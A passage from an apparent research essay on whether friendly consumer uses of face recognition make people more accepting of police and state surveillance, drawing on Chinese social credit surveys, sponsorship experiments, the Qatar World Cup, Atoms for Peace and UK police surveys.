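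The state's cameras are older than face payment. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, date the first networks in transport hubs and other public places to the early 2000s. By the end of that decade cameras covered urban neighbourhoods, and the authorities later added face recognition. Kostka and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 170 million cameras in 2018, and evidence that the state has used face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in Xinjiang. Most people who used face payment had therefore lived with police cameras for years, so if they are comfortable with both, it is hard to tell which they got used to first.

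Chinese law requires technology companies to share data with the authorities on request. Chen and Zhan interviewed police officers in a southern city in 2022 and found that access depended on the kind of data. Officers needed approval from the province to see what someone had written on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. The city could give them phone location records, which they liked best. They could also get footage from cameras in housing compounds, in some cases through a direct link.

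During the pandemic, health codes on Alipay and WeChat limited where people could go according to their risk of infection. Machines at the entrances of hospitals, schools and housing compounds checked people's codes and faces together. Some local authorities later used the codes to stop people from travelling to banks to withdraw their money, as Chinese state media reported.

### What social credit is

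The Chinese government does not give every citizen a national social credit score, although foreign news reports have often said that it does. Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, call social credit a package of many different policies, and much of it concerns companies and debts.

In 2014 the central government published a plan to build a national social credit system by 2020. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, counts 43 city governments that had started pilot schemes by 2018, each with its own rules. Most of these schemes share records between departments and make little use of advanced algorithms. Cities reward people they consider trustworthy by putting them on "redlists", and put others on blacklists. A blacklisted person may be unable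 to take certain trains, get a loan or a government job, or send a child to a good school. Some cities also shame people on billboards. At least ten local governments wrote punishments for petitioners and protesters into their rules.

Companies run separate schemes that people choose to join. The best known is Sesame Credit, which belongs to the same business group as Alipay and lets customers with good scores rent things without a deposit. *Closing regulatory loopholes or imposing total control?*, published by the German political foundation FES, compares such schemes to computer games, with the app displaying the player's high score. Social credit thus includes both friendly applications such as Sesame Credit and coercive ones that can bar people from trains.

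### Who approves

The best-known survey, Kostka's *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), questioned 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. Of these, 80 per cent somewhat or strongly approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was strongest among respondents who were older, wealthier, better educated or urban. Kostka found that educated city dwellers, who might be expected to worry most about privacy, saw social credit as a source of benefits and a way to make people deal honestly with each other.

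More than 80 per cent of the respondents used a commercial scheme. A later survey casts doubt on attitude transfer, the possibility that their liking for Sesame Credit carried over to the government's blacklists. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports on 1,173 urban adults whom researchers from the University of California San Diego surveyed in early 2020. Those who used commercial credit apps were generally unsupportive of the state's systems. This is only a correlation, but attitude transfer should produce the opposite.

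China Data Lab's *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* reports that members of the Communist Party were also less likely than ordinary citizens to support surveillance and punishment by state systems. This may be because members know more about what the state does with its records, or have more to lose from them. Rieger and colleagues, who surveyed students at three Chinese universities in 2018 and 2019, warned against concluding that such policies have broad approval.

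### Telling students about the repression

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people approve because they know only the agreeable part. In 2019 they ran an experiment with 750 students at three elite universities in the east, north and west of the country. They randomly assigned each student to one of four groups:

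- a control group, which got no extra information about how the system is used;
- a group that read about its role in keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident;
- a group that read about its role in repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government;
- a group that read about both.

They then measured the students' support for the system, which averaged 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12 per cent, to roughly 6.6. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, presumably because the students had heard similar stories many times before.

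The effect was larger among students who got their information only from state media. To see what such people would have learned, the researchers read 646 reports on social credit from the three most important state outlets. Only about 18 (2.8 per cent) were at all negative, and just one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

Xu and colleagues attribute the system's popularity to information control. They argue that digital surveillance lets a government pick out a few critics and punish them quietly, so most people never see repression happen. Propaganda and censorship, they add, hide much of what people might otherwise hear about. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users across China, support was higher among people who had learned about social credit from state media.

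That last result is weak evidence on its own, because people who trust the government are more likely both to follow state media and to support government policies. The experiment avoids this problem by using random assignment, so it is good evidence that some of the approval depended on people not knowing, or not thinking about, how the system can be used against critics.

Most of the approval remained, however, and the average student was still in the upper half of the scale after reading about a punished critic. Some students probably already knew that the system punished critics and supported it anyway. SCCEI's summary gives one possible reason: Chinese people have lived through food-safety scandals, broken contracts and corruption, and those with the least trust in others support social credit most. *Protecting society from itself* (University of Vienna, 2026) describes a study of Chinese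 social media in which Christoph Steinhardt and Christian Göbel found that the state had some success in presenting the system as protection against a society without norms.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about friendly applications. Punishing drunk drivers is a popular use of state power, but nobody signs up for it as they do for face payment. The students answered just after reading, so the effect may have faded later. Still, the experiment shows that support can be high when people know mainly the good side of a technology, and lower once they learn about the other side. Survey questions about "social credit" or "face recognition" that leave out what the state does with it may be measuring support among people who know mainly the good side.

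### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Chen and Zhan ran a similar experiment in the spring of 2023 with 2,133 Chinese internet users recruited through two survey companies. Everyone first read that cameras, face recognition and phone tracking help catch criminals and had helped control the pandemic. Some then read that the state uses these tools to monitor citizens, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples of repression came from state media and included the health codes that kept people from their bank deposits. Participants rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

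| Surveillance | Average support | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in housing compounds | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking the location of phones | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on phones | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

People accepted cameras far more readily than phone surveillance, and information about repression changed their views of cameras less. This matters for face recognition because people in China have lived with police cameras longer than with any other form of surveillance. Chen and Zhan think people mind phone surveillance more because it follows individuals everywhere and is hard to avoid.

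In their data, people who had installed a camera at home were slightly more supportive of cameras in housing compounds, by 0.09 points after adjustment for political trust and worries about safety and privacy. Information about repression lowered support on the same question by about twice as much. Heavier phone users, by contrast, were less supportive of the state analysing what people do on their phones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using a device generally made people comfortable with surveillance through it. The camera result fits attitude transfer, but it may also be that people who already like cameras are more likely to buy one.

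Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, asked people in five other countries about a digital platform that would make dealing with the government easier, but would also combine citizens' data with sources such as street cameras to hold lawbreakers to account. In Russia, 70.1 per cent of those who heard only this description approved, compared with 45.9 per cent of those also told that the platform could ban someone from public transport for joining an unauthorised protest. Support also fell significantly in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. The drop in the United States, where initial support was lowest, was small enough that chance could explain it.

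So the effect does not depend on living in China or under a dictatorship. People in Germany or Estonia, where the press is free, may also think first of shorter queues when someone proposes a new government platform, and like the platform less after being reminded what else it could do.

Public support also depends on the kind of behaviour monitored. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, an experiment with 1,600 people in China, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) found that a Western account of social credit lowered support when it described the system as monitoring social behaviour, but not when it described the system as monitoring finances.

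### Whether people say what they think

Respondents in all these surveys could have worried about giving the wrong answer. Kostka acknowledged that they may have been careful, though personal interviews also found high approval. Freie Universität Berlin reported that 18 per cent of respondents in Kostka's survey said they had changed what they posted on social media, and dropped contacts, because of social credit. People who are this careful online might also be careful when answering an online survey.

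Researchers can estimate how much people hide their opinions with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a few harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, without asking which. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.1, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has said so directly. The method fails for people who agree with everything or nothing on the list, since their total reveals their view of the sensitive statement.

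*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* used list experiments and found that support for the party was between 50 and 70 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent when researchers asked directly. An earlier list experiment by the political scientist Wenfang Tang found no such gap, but its statements protected people's anonymity less well. Nobody seems to have run a list experiment on social credit. If people exaggerated their support for it as much as they did for the party, true support would be well below 80 per cent but could still be a majority.

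Respondents' caution biases the experiments less than it biases the polls. If every student in the 2019 experiment overstated their support by one point, the group averages would be too high, but the difference between the groups would be the same. However, the treatment itself may make students more careful, because reading about someone punished for criticising the government gives them a new reason not to criticise it. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, found that people in Kazakhstan who believed they were under surveillance were less willing to express political views. If the treatment made the Chinese students more cautious in this way, the true fall in support was larger than 12 per cent.

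Chen and Zhan tried to check for caution among respondents by comparing how often each person answered "don't know" or "hard to say" to political questions and to harmless ones. Adjusting for this hardly changed their results. But this method wouldn't catch people who give a false answer instead of avoiding the question.

Another experiment gives more reason for doubt. Guo and Kostka's *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing* describes an online experiment with 4,507 people in China, a quarter of them party members. Participants read a story about a fictional person, and in most versions the state watched or censored that person. When participants imagined themselves in the story, the surveillance made them much less favourable to such practices. When they were asked about the government's real policies, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. People may have hidden their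 opinions about the real government, found ways to excuse it, or seen no reason to change their minds about real policies because of an invented character.

Guo and Kostka also held 50 interviews with 64 people, mostly in person. In four interviews, the researchers took notes by hand instead of recording, and the interviewees were guarded and evasive from the start. Two of these interviewees were among those who said that street cameras didn't bother them. Such remarks may be sincere signs of normalisation, but a nervous person would say the same to a stranger asking about the police.

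### Objecting to compulsory scans

People in China have objected more openly to companies. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told annual pass holders they would have to enter by face scan instead of fingerprint. Guo Bing, a law lecturer with a pass, refused and sued. A court ruled in 2020 that the park had broken its contract and ordered it to pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160, and delete his facial data. In 2021 a higher court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well. The courts did not forbid face entry in general.

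Guo accepted one biometric system but rejected another at the same gate, in the city where face payment began. As a lawyer, he may not have been typical, but many people shared his wish for a choice. In a survey of 6,100 Chinese people that Kostka and colleagues cite, 75 per cent wanted the option of traditional identification and 83 per cent wanted more control over their data. People who gave these answers could still like face payment, because they can decline it and pay with their phone instead.

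Trust in the state could also explain why Chinese people accept face recognition. In the four-country survey, only 17 per cent of Chinese respondents accepted face recognition managed by private companies, while 60 per cent accepted it when the central government was in charge. Some of that gap may reflect caution, since criticising a company is safer than criticising the government. But if even part of the gap is real, confidence in the companies that sell consumer face recognition can't be the main reason Chinese people accept the state's use of it.

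China's first rules specifically for face recognition, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), came into force on 1 June 2025. They bar a business from making a face scan the only way to prove who someone is if another method would serve the same purpose. People who refuse the scan must get a reasonable and convenient alternative, so a wildlife park could no longer require face scans for entry, as the one in Hangzhou did. The final text is looser than the 2023 draft, and Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) attributes the changes partly to a wish not to restrain the technology too much.

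The rules treat public security differently. They allow face recognition in public places only if it is needed to maintain public security and a sign is posted, and they ban it in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. People walking past such a camera have no alternative to being scanned, and the right to refuse a scan does not apply where the state has made other rules about checking identity by face. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, and they do not require the police to ask a court before searching for a face. The rules would make Guo's case against the park much easier, but they would not let him opt out of a police camera on the road outside.

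## What experiments on sponsorship and image campaigns found

Companies put their names on football shirts, and governments bid to host tournaments, partly because they hope that people who enjoy the sport will think better of them. The claim about friendly applications depends on a similar effect, in which people who like their phones become more accepting of police cameras. Sponsorship is much easier to study, because researchers can randomise who sees an advertisement but not who owns an iPhone. None of this research concerns face recognition, but it gives some idea of when liking one thing improves people's opinion of another, and what prevents it.

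### How a sponsor borrows an image

When a brand sponsors an event, people may begin to associate the brand with the things the event brings to mind. This is called image transfer by marketing researchers, for whom a brand's image is whatever people associate with it. Gwinner (1997), in *A model of image creation and image transfer in event sponsorship*, adapted the idea from research on celebrity endorsement. Gwinner and Eaton (1999), in *Building Brand Image through Event Sponsorship*, then tested it on 360 business students.

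Gwinner and Eaton expected the result to depend on fit. A sponsor has functional fit with an event if the participants use its product, as racing drivers use tyres. It has image fit if the sponsor and event have similar reputations, as an expensive car and a golf championship might. With the help of other students, they chose one sponsor-event pair with each kind of fit and one with neither.

Half of the 360 students saw mock magazine advertisements, each with a sponsor's logo on a photograph of the event, and the other half saw none. All the students rated from 1 to 7 how well ten adjectives described each event and how well they described the brand. A student who gave "mature" a 2 for the golf and a 5 for the car put them 3 points apart on that adjective. The ten gaps add up to a distance between 0 and 60.

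| Event and sponsor | Kind of fit | Distance without the advertisement | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Open golf, Acura cars | Image | 18.6 | 14.2 |
| Indianapolis 500 motor race, Goodyear tyres | Functional | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| Football World Cup, Camel cigarettes | Neither | 31.9 | 34.3 |

The advertisements made the images of event and brand more similar in the two pairs that fitted, but less similar for Camel and the World Cup. That decrease wasn't statistically significant in the students' adjective ratings, but it was when they rated directly whether the two had consistent images. Gwinner and Eaton suspect that students found the pairing absurd because sport seems healthy and cigarettes don't, and so came to see the two as even less alike. Associating police surveillance with a friendly application could backfire in a similar way.

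Image transfer is also not quite the same as liking. The adjectives for the Indianapolis 500 included "dangerous" and "aggressive", so Goodyear's image could become more like the race's without anyone thinking better of its tyres. Gwinner and Eaton assumed that the image passed from the event to the brand, but their measure would give the same result if it had passed from the brand to the event. They measured the effect after a single exposure and did not check how long it lasted. The questionnaire for the group that saw the advertisements also had "Product Sponsorship" in its title, which may have prompted some students to look for a connection.

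Fit also mattered outside the classroom. *Image transfer in sports sponsorships* (2005), a study of several sponsors at a large sporting event, found that fit was the main influence on how strongly an image transferred. Being more involved in the event also helped, but less. Exposure to the sponsorship had no significant effect overall. This counts somewhat against the idea that people come to accept things simply by encountering them often, but seeing logos for a day is very different from unlocking a phone for years.

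### Good deeds and better wine

The four experiments in Chernev and Blair (2015), *Doing Well by Doing Good*, come closer to testing the effect of liking. They concern the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone or something improves people's judgement of its particular qualities. Chernev and Blair asked whether a company's gifts to charity make its products seem to work better. Of the 44 senior managers they surveyed, 86 per cent thought the gifts would not have this effect.

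In one experiment, 56 people on an executive course tasted a red wine and read about the winery. Some also read that the winery gave 10 per cent of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. This group rated the wine 5.07 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.36 among the others. The donation raised ratings among people who knew little about wine but not among those who knew a lot. This result is rather weak on its own, because the estimated effect is about 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test.

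The other experiments suggest that a company's motives for donating affect how people rate its products. Chernev and Blair had 236 people judge a hair-loss treatment from before-and-after photographs of a man's scalp. Beforehand, some participants thought about companies that donate because it is right, and others about companies that donate for publicity. Learning that the treatment's maker gave to charity raised the rating from 4.70 to 5.08 out of 7 in the first group and made no significant difference in the second. A donation improved ratings of a tooth whitener when people read about it in an independent news report, but not in the company's own advertisement. Participants rated a program for sharpening scanned text 4.62 out of 7 when the company donated out of conviction and 3.53 when it wanted good press. This difference came from people who thought companies ought to give something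 back.

If friendly applications worked like this, a company that advertised its own kindness would gain little, and people who knew the technology well would be the hardest to influence. But the companies in these experiments gave money to causes unrelated to how their products worked. Chernev and Blair warn that the effect might reverse when the good deed and the product belong to the same field. Shoppers sometimes assume, for example, that a greener product is weaker. A camera company that finds lost dogs does its good deed with its own product, but the warning may not apply, since nobody would conclude from a successful search that the cameras are bad at finding people. People might instead conclude that the cameras are good at it and be alarmed, but none of the experiments measured this reaction.

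### The World Cup in Qatar

Qatar hosted the men's football World Cup in November and December 2022, and critics accused it of "sportswashing", using sport to improve the reputation of a repressive government. They pointed to the exploitation of migrant workers, discrimination against women and laws against homosexuality. In *How Qatar Became a World Leader in Sportswashing*, Ganji (2022) described the billions Qatar had spent as a bet that people's love of football would make them fonder of the country. The Camel advertisement had also paired the World Cup with something many people disliked, but it was shown to students in a classroom, while Qatar's bet involved real audiences and a great deal of news coverage.

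Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of sportswashing*, ran a survey experiment in the three weeks before the tournament. They had registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. The main analysis covers 14,017 adults in Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person read one of three short texts, chosen at random:

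- a neutral text, with the dates and the number of teams and matches;
- a text on human rights, which mentioned reports of about 6,500 deaths among migrant workers, the ban on homosexuality and the treatment of women;
- a text on efficiency, which drew on material from Qatar's tourism ministry and described a stadium made largely of recycled material, good transport links and 20,000 volunteers.

People then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the decision to choose Qatar had been reasonable, that Qatar would organise the tournament well, and that hosting it would improve the country's reputation. The researchers combined the three answers into one score.

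Compared with the neutral text, the text on human rights lowered the score and the text on efficiency raised it. The gap between those two groups was close to three-quarters of a point, or about 0.6 standard deviations (SD = 1.18), which is large for a single paragraph of text. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of the efficiency text would have rated Qatar higher than nearly three-quarters of the people who read about human rights. The human rights text accounted for more than half of the gap, so the efficiency text raised the score by less than 0.4 points.

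The texts also had much smaller effects in Germany and Sweden than in Romania and Hungary. Before reading them, around 90 per cent of Germans and Swedes who gave an opinion thought Qatar respected human rights poorly, compared with about 70 per cent of Italians and Poles. Romanians were evenly divided. Gerschewski and colleagues attribute the difference in effects to the media. WZB Berlin Social Science Center's *Critical reporting weakens the effect of “sportswashing”* (2024) explains that Germans and Swedes had already heard the criticism, while in countries with less varied media it was new. This seems plausible, and the texts did have much larger effects on people who said they couldn't judge human rights in Qatar. But eight countries are too few to separate the effect of the media from that of other differences between them.

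The text on human rights had less effect on keen football fans than on other people, while the text on efficiency affected fans as much as other people. The fans may have already known about the abuses. Gerschewski and colleagues also suggest that fans might have discounted bad news about something they were looking forward to. If the second explanation is right, people who love a gadget may also discount bad news about how the police use the same technology, even if the gadget has not made them like the police any more.

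The experiment compared descriptions of the tournament, but it could not measure the effect of hosting itself, because even the neutral group read about the World Cup. No participant read both the praise and the criticism, though most newspaper readers would have seen both, and the researchers do not know how long the effects lasted. The questions concerned Qatar as a host, and someone can expect a government to run a tournament well without approving of how it treats its workers. Students in China likewise became less supportive of social credit after reading about repression, which suggests that approval often depends on which facts people have in mind.

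### What happened when the tournament began

In *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, on the Journal of Politics blog, Christian Gläßel, Adam Scharpf and Pearce Edwards describe how they surveyed more than 2,000 people in Germany just before and just after the World Cup started. They finished before Germany's first match so that the result could not affect the answers.

Qatar gained almost nothing directly. Germans did not change their views of its influence, technology, organisational ability or appeal as a holiday destination, or of how it treated workers and gay people. They seemed to become more positive about women's situation there, but with so many questions asked, a single change could easily be due to chance. According to Hertie School's *In the media*, larger surveys in several European countries fit the finding that the tournament did little for Qatar's image.

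Respondents did become more sympathetic towards the Arab world as a whole, perhaps because the opening ceremony drew on regional traditions. The event therefore improved opinions of the region, but not of the government that had paid for it. Similarly, someone who enjoys unlocking a phone with a glance might warm to the phone's maker, or to face recognition in general, without warming to the police.

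Germans also became more critical of how their own media reported on Qatar, more opposed to boycotts and more sceptical about efforts to strengthen the rights of gay people and migrants in Germany. On Twitter, complaints about Qatar and FIFA, football's governing body, almost disappeared once the ceremony began, and nearly all the users who responded complained about the critical coverage instead. German searches for "lying press" jumped. A popular event may help a repressive host by making its critics look like spoilsports. This would differ from attitude transfer, since people could tire of hearing about the abuses without thinking any better of the country.

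The survey had no comparison group that missed the start of the World Cup, so anything else in the news that week could have contributed to the changes. German coverage had been highly critical, and people may have been reacting to it more than to the ceremony. PoliSciData's *Qatar World Cup Didn't Boost Qatar's Image* adds that the 2025 study does not establish how long the changes lasted or whether they would appear in other countries.

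Later work adds little about cause and effect. Schneider, Boman and colleagues (2026), in *Crisis severity in sportswashing*, surveyed Americans who said they had watched the tournament. Those who considered the abuses more severe trusted the Qatari government less and were less willing to visit the country or speak well of it. Watching the football evidently didn't make everyone forget the abuse of workers, but people who already distrusted Qatar may also have been more likely to see the abuses as severe.

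### Atoms for Peace

The American campaign for peaceful atomic energy in the 1950s is a closer parallel to consumer AI than football sponsorship is, because nuclear reactors and bombs share technology, whereas a football match and a prison do not.

The historian Kuznick (2011) quotes the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, at which President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" on using atomic weapons. A Defense Department consultant, Stefan Possony, had argued that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy was also serving constructive purposes. His argument is almost identical to the claim about friendly applications, but he was recommending it as a policy. In December 1953 Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations, promising to share the benefits of peaceful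 atomic power. In Tanaka and Kuznick (2011), *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the “Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power”*, Yuki Tanaka stresses that the government also wanted to contain the Soviet Union and get Western nations to take American nuclear fuel and technology.

Japan was a particularly hard audience. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen-bomb test contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, and by the following year 32 million people, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. The United States responded with films, lectures and an exhibition that covered electricity, cancer treatment and food preservation and carefully avoided military uses. The exhibition opened in Tokyo in November 1955 and later drew 110,000 visitors in three weeks in Hiroshima. When it returned to Hiroshima in 1958 as part of a larger fair, the organisers put it in the museum built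 to commemorate the atomic bombing, so nuclear-powered planes and trains were on show in the same building as relics of the attack.

Opinion of atomic energy improved, though not smoothly. In an American government survey in April 1956, 60 per cent of Japanese respondents expected nuclear energy to be more of a curse than a boon. According to a classified report on the campaign, the share who associated the word "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70 per cent in 1956 to 30 per cent in 1958. The report came from the government running the campaign, so it deserves some suspicion. Japan also had its own reasons to favour nuclear energy, since it had few energy resources and wanted to become a modern industrial power. *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* (Takekawa, 2012) found that the country's three biggest newspapers had been endorsing peaceful uses, and distinguishing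 them from weapons, since 1945, before the campaign began.

These polls measured opinion of atomic energy, but Possony's argument was about the bomb. Kuznick cites no poll showing that the Japanese became more willing to accept nuclear weapons, and their actions suggest that they didn't. In August 1956, survivors of the bombings founded a national association at a congress against atomic and hydrogen bombs in Nagasaki. One of their leaders, the philosopher Moritaki Ichiro, campaigned ardently to abolish nuclear weapons, and he called there for nuclear energy to be used for human happiness. Tanaka judges that most people in Hiroshima, including many survivors, came to welcome nuclear energy while still opposing nuclear weapons. This is a historian's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the events well.

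The friendly use thus became popular in Japan, with no sign that it made the coercive use popular. Japan may be an extreme case, since few other peoples had such strong reasons to distinguish between the two. Atoms for Peace was a propaganda campaign that also targeted Americans, according to a description, published by the American Institute of Physics, of Kenneth Osgood's history *Total Cold War*. People who had never been bombed might have been easier to persuade.

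American officials later tried to make the connection more direct with Project Plowshare, which proposed using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release oil so that the public would see the explosive itself doing something useful. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that the project was meant to make world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests". Kuznick writes that it achieved its goals, but Strauss's remark is evidence only of what those goals were. The American arsenal grew from a little over 1,000 weapons to about 22,000 during Eisenhower's presidency, though, as with Moscow's cameras, that growth doesn't show that opinion had changed.

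### What carries over to consumer AI

The warning about fit probably applies to AI surveillance too, as does the finding that unpleasant facts strongly affect opinion. In Europe, a paragraph about workers' deaths changed opinion more than one about fine stadiums. A company that wants people to like its face recognition therefore has good reason to talk about phones and family albums and not mention the police, much as the organisers of the atomic exhibition left out the bomb.

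But a sponsor also needs people to notice the connection. The mock advertisement put Camel's logo on a picture of the World Cup, and people who watched the 2022 tournament almost certainly knew that Qatar was the host. iPhones carry no police branding, so many owners may never think of street cameras when they unlock their phones. The connection is easier to see in Ring's advertisement about the lost dog.

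A sponsor gains goodwill from an event that reveals nothing about the sponsor's conduct. A football match, for example, doesn't show how Qatar treats its workers. A consumer application, by contrast, demonstrates the capability that the police would use. This can reassure people that the technology works, but it can also show them for the first time what it could do to them. The sponsorship experiments provide little evidence about which reaction to expect, and even less about a product that someone uses every day for years, because most of them measured opinions within minutes.

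Gwinner and Eaton asked what would happen if a sponsor had functional fit with an event but a very different image, and left the question to later researchers. Phone unlocking and police face recognition fit that description well, because they use much the same software but have different reputations. The answer probably depends on what people already think of the police. Someone who trusts them may find the pairing as natural as Goodyear at a motor race, while someone who fears them may find it more like Camel at the World Cup. Researchers who show people a friendly application and then ask about police cameras should therefore measure trust in the police beforehand and report results separately for those who trust the police and those who fear them.

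## Repeated surveys on police face recognition in England and Wales

Researchers began asking people in Britain about police face recognition in 2019, when only a few forces were trying live cameras. Police have since used face recognition far more, so later surveys can show whether people accept it more readily as it becomes ordinary. Several surveys also measured trust in the police, which may affect how people react to the technology.

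### Three uses and their spread

All police forces in England and Wales can search a database of mugshots for a suspect's face. They run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national police database, according to *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a consultation paper from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

Ten of the 43 forces had used live face recognition by December 2025, and Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, has since listed 14. The cameras are usually mounted on vans. In January 2026 the government said it would raise the number of vans from ten to 50, though it later spoke of tripling the number. London's Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026 and made 173 arrests. EC1 Echo, a local newspaper, described another trial that would move between London stations until November.

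Officers in South Wales and Gwent also have a phone app much like Mobile Fortify, but it searches pictures taken after arrests rather than for travel.

### What the Home Office found

The Home Office ran its survey from 6 to 24 January 2025. Researchers invited 9,676 people, chosen at random from a panel recruited by home address, and 3,920 gave usable answers. They invited extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales, then weighted the answers to match the population. After weighting, the sample was about as informative as a simple random sample of 2,706, so the main result has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The sample is better than most in this field, although six in ten of those invited didn't answer.

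Support for police use was 64 per cent, including only 14 per cent who supported it strongly, and opposition was 11 per cent. Half the respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about face recognition in general, but only 25 per cent had heard that much about police use, and 11 per cent had never heard of police using it. Many people therefore judged police use while knowing the technology mainly from elsewhere, perhaps from their phones. None of the published questions is about phones, so the survey can't show whether people who unlock their phones with their face were more supportive.

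There is some evidence that people confuse verification, which phones use to unlock, with identification, which police cameras use. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports on six focus groups held in Britain, Australia and China in 2019. The researchers explained the difference, but participants in every group confused the two at some point. Attitudes can transfer from phones to police cameras only if people connect them, and this confusion suggests that some do. But the connection could transfer suspicion as easily as liking. Only 20 of the participants were British, and some of them had thought that police face recognition existed only on television.

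In the Home Office survey, support was much higher among people who trusted the police. It was 81 per cent among those who trusted them completely, 72 per cent among those who trusted them somewhat, 46 per cent among those who did not trust them very much and 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all. Even in that last group, less than half (39 per cent) were opposed.

Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, had found something similar in a survey of 1,092 Londoners, just under 60 per cent of whom considered live face recognition acceptable. Those who accepted it differed from those who didn't mainly in their concern about privacy. Trust in the police seemed to ease that concern, and legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of the police's right to decide what is appropriate, seemed to ease it even more. Opinions of the police predicted acceptance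 much better than worries about crime did. Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford suggest that people care more about who uses the technology than about what it is meant to achieve.

I don't think that has to conflict with Kugler's American surveys, even though it seems to. In those surveys, the purpose of a search mattered a great deal.

Bradford and colleagues compared different people's views of one use, and trust could explain why some people accept more surveillance than others. Kugler compared views of different uses, where purpose could explain why the same person accepts cameras at an airport but objects to them in a park.

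Neither British survey proves that trust in the police causes support for face recognition. Favouring strict policing may lead someone both to trust the police and to like the cameras. But if support depends mostly on opinions of the police, a pleasant experience with a phone can affect it less.

### Finding vulnerable people instead of suspects

The police probably come closest to a friendly application when they use face recognition to look for someone who needs help. The Home Office described to respondents a police van scanning passers-by for suspects, and later the same kind of van looking for a vulnerable person whose welfare was in doubt. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

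| Is this acceptable? | Looking for suspects | Looking for vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 24 | 31 |
| Usually | 35 | 35 |
| Sometimes | 29 | 26 |
| Never | 8 | 5 |
| Don't know | 4 | 4 |

The share of people who found police face recognition at least sometimes acceptable rose from 88 per cent for the search for suspects to 91 per cent for the kinder purpose. It had little room to rise further because so few people had rejected the search for suspects. The share who said "always" rose by seven points, a clearer but still small difference.

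Location mattered far more. Live cameras at airports were acceptable to 81 per cent of respondents, compared with 37 per cent for cameras on residential streets. In high-crime areas, 79 per cent thought them always or usually acceptable, compared with 36 per cent in low-crime areas. This suggests that a police force might gain more support by choosing carefully where it uses the cameras than by talking about missing people.

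These answers don't show whether using face recognition to find vulnerable people makes the public more accepting of its use to find suspects. Only 14 per cent had heard much about police using live cameras to find vulnerable people, so this use can hardly have shaped opinion by then. In the Home Office questionnaire, everyone also read about suspects first. A survey could test the effect inexpensively by reversing the order for a random half of respondents. If those who read about vulnerable people first were more willing to accept the search for suspects, some of their approval of the first use would have carried over to the second.

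### Comfort held steady while trust fell

The best evidence of change over time comes from a survey that the University of Reading reported in early 2026. Kay Ritchie of the University of Lincoln and Katie Gray of Reading asked 1,001 people in England and Wales questions that Ritchie's team had put to 1,107 people across the UK six years earlier.

| Percentage who | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable with police searching for people on a watchlist | 79 | almost 80 |
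| Trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly | 63 | about 55 |
| Agreed with police using it to find missing people | 86 | 89 |
| Agreed with police using it to find people who had committed a crime | 90 | 89 |

Chance would rarely produce an eight-point fall in samples of this size, but the samples may have differed in other ways. Ritchie and colleagues collected the earlier answers between 28 December 2019 and 29 January 2020 from volunteers with an average age of 34 on MTurk and Prolific, websites that pay people for small tasks. The article about the 2026 survey doesn't describe how the researchers recruited respondents. People over 55 tend to be more favourable, so if the 2026 respondents were older, comfort may really have fallen. People may also have lost trust in the police for reasons unrelated to cameras.

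It may look odd that comfort held up if trust matters so much. The Home Office figures suggest why. Support was about 73 per cent among people who trusted the police completely or somewhat and about 42 per cent among the rest, a difference of 31 points. Suppose 8 per cent of the public stopped trusting the police and took on the views of those who already didn't. Overall support would fall by

0.08 × 31 ≈ 2.5 points

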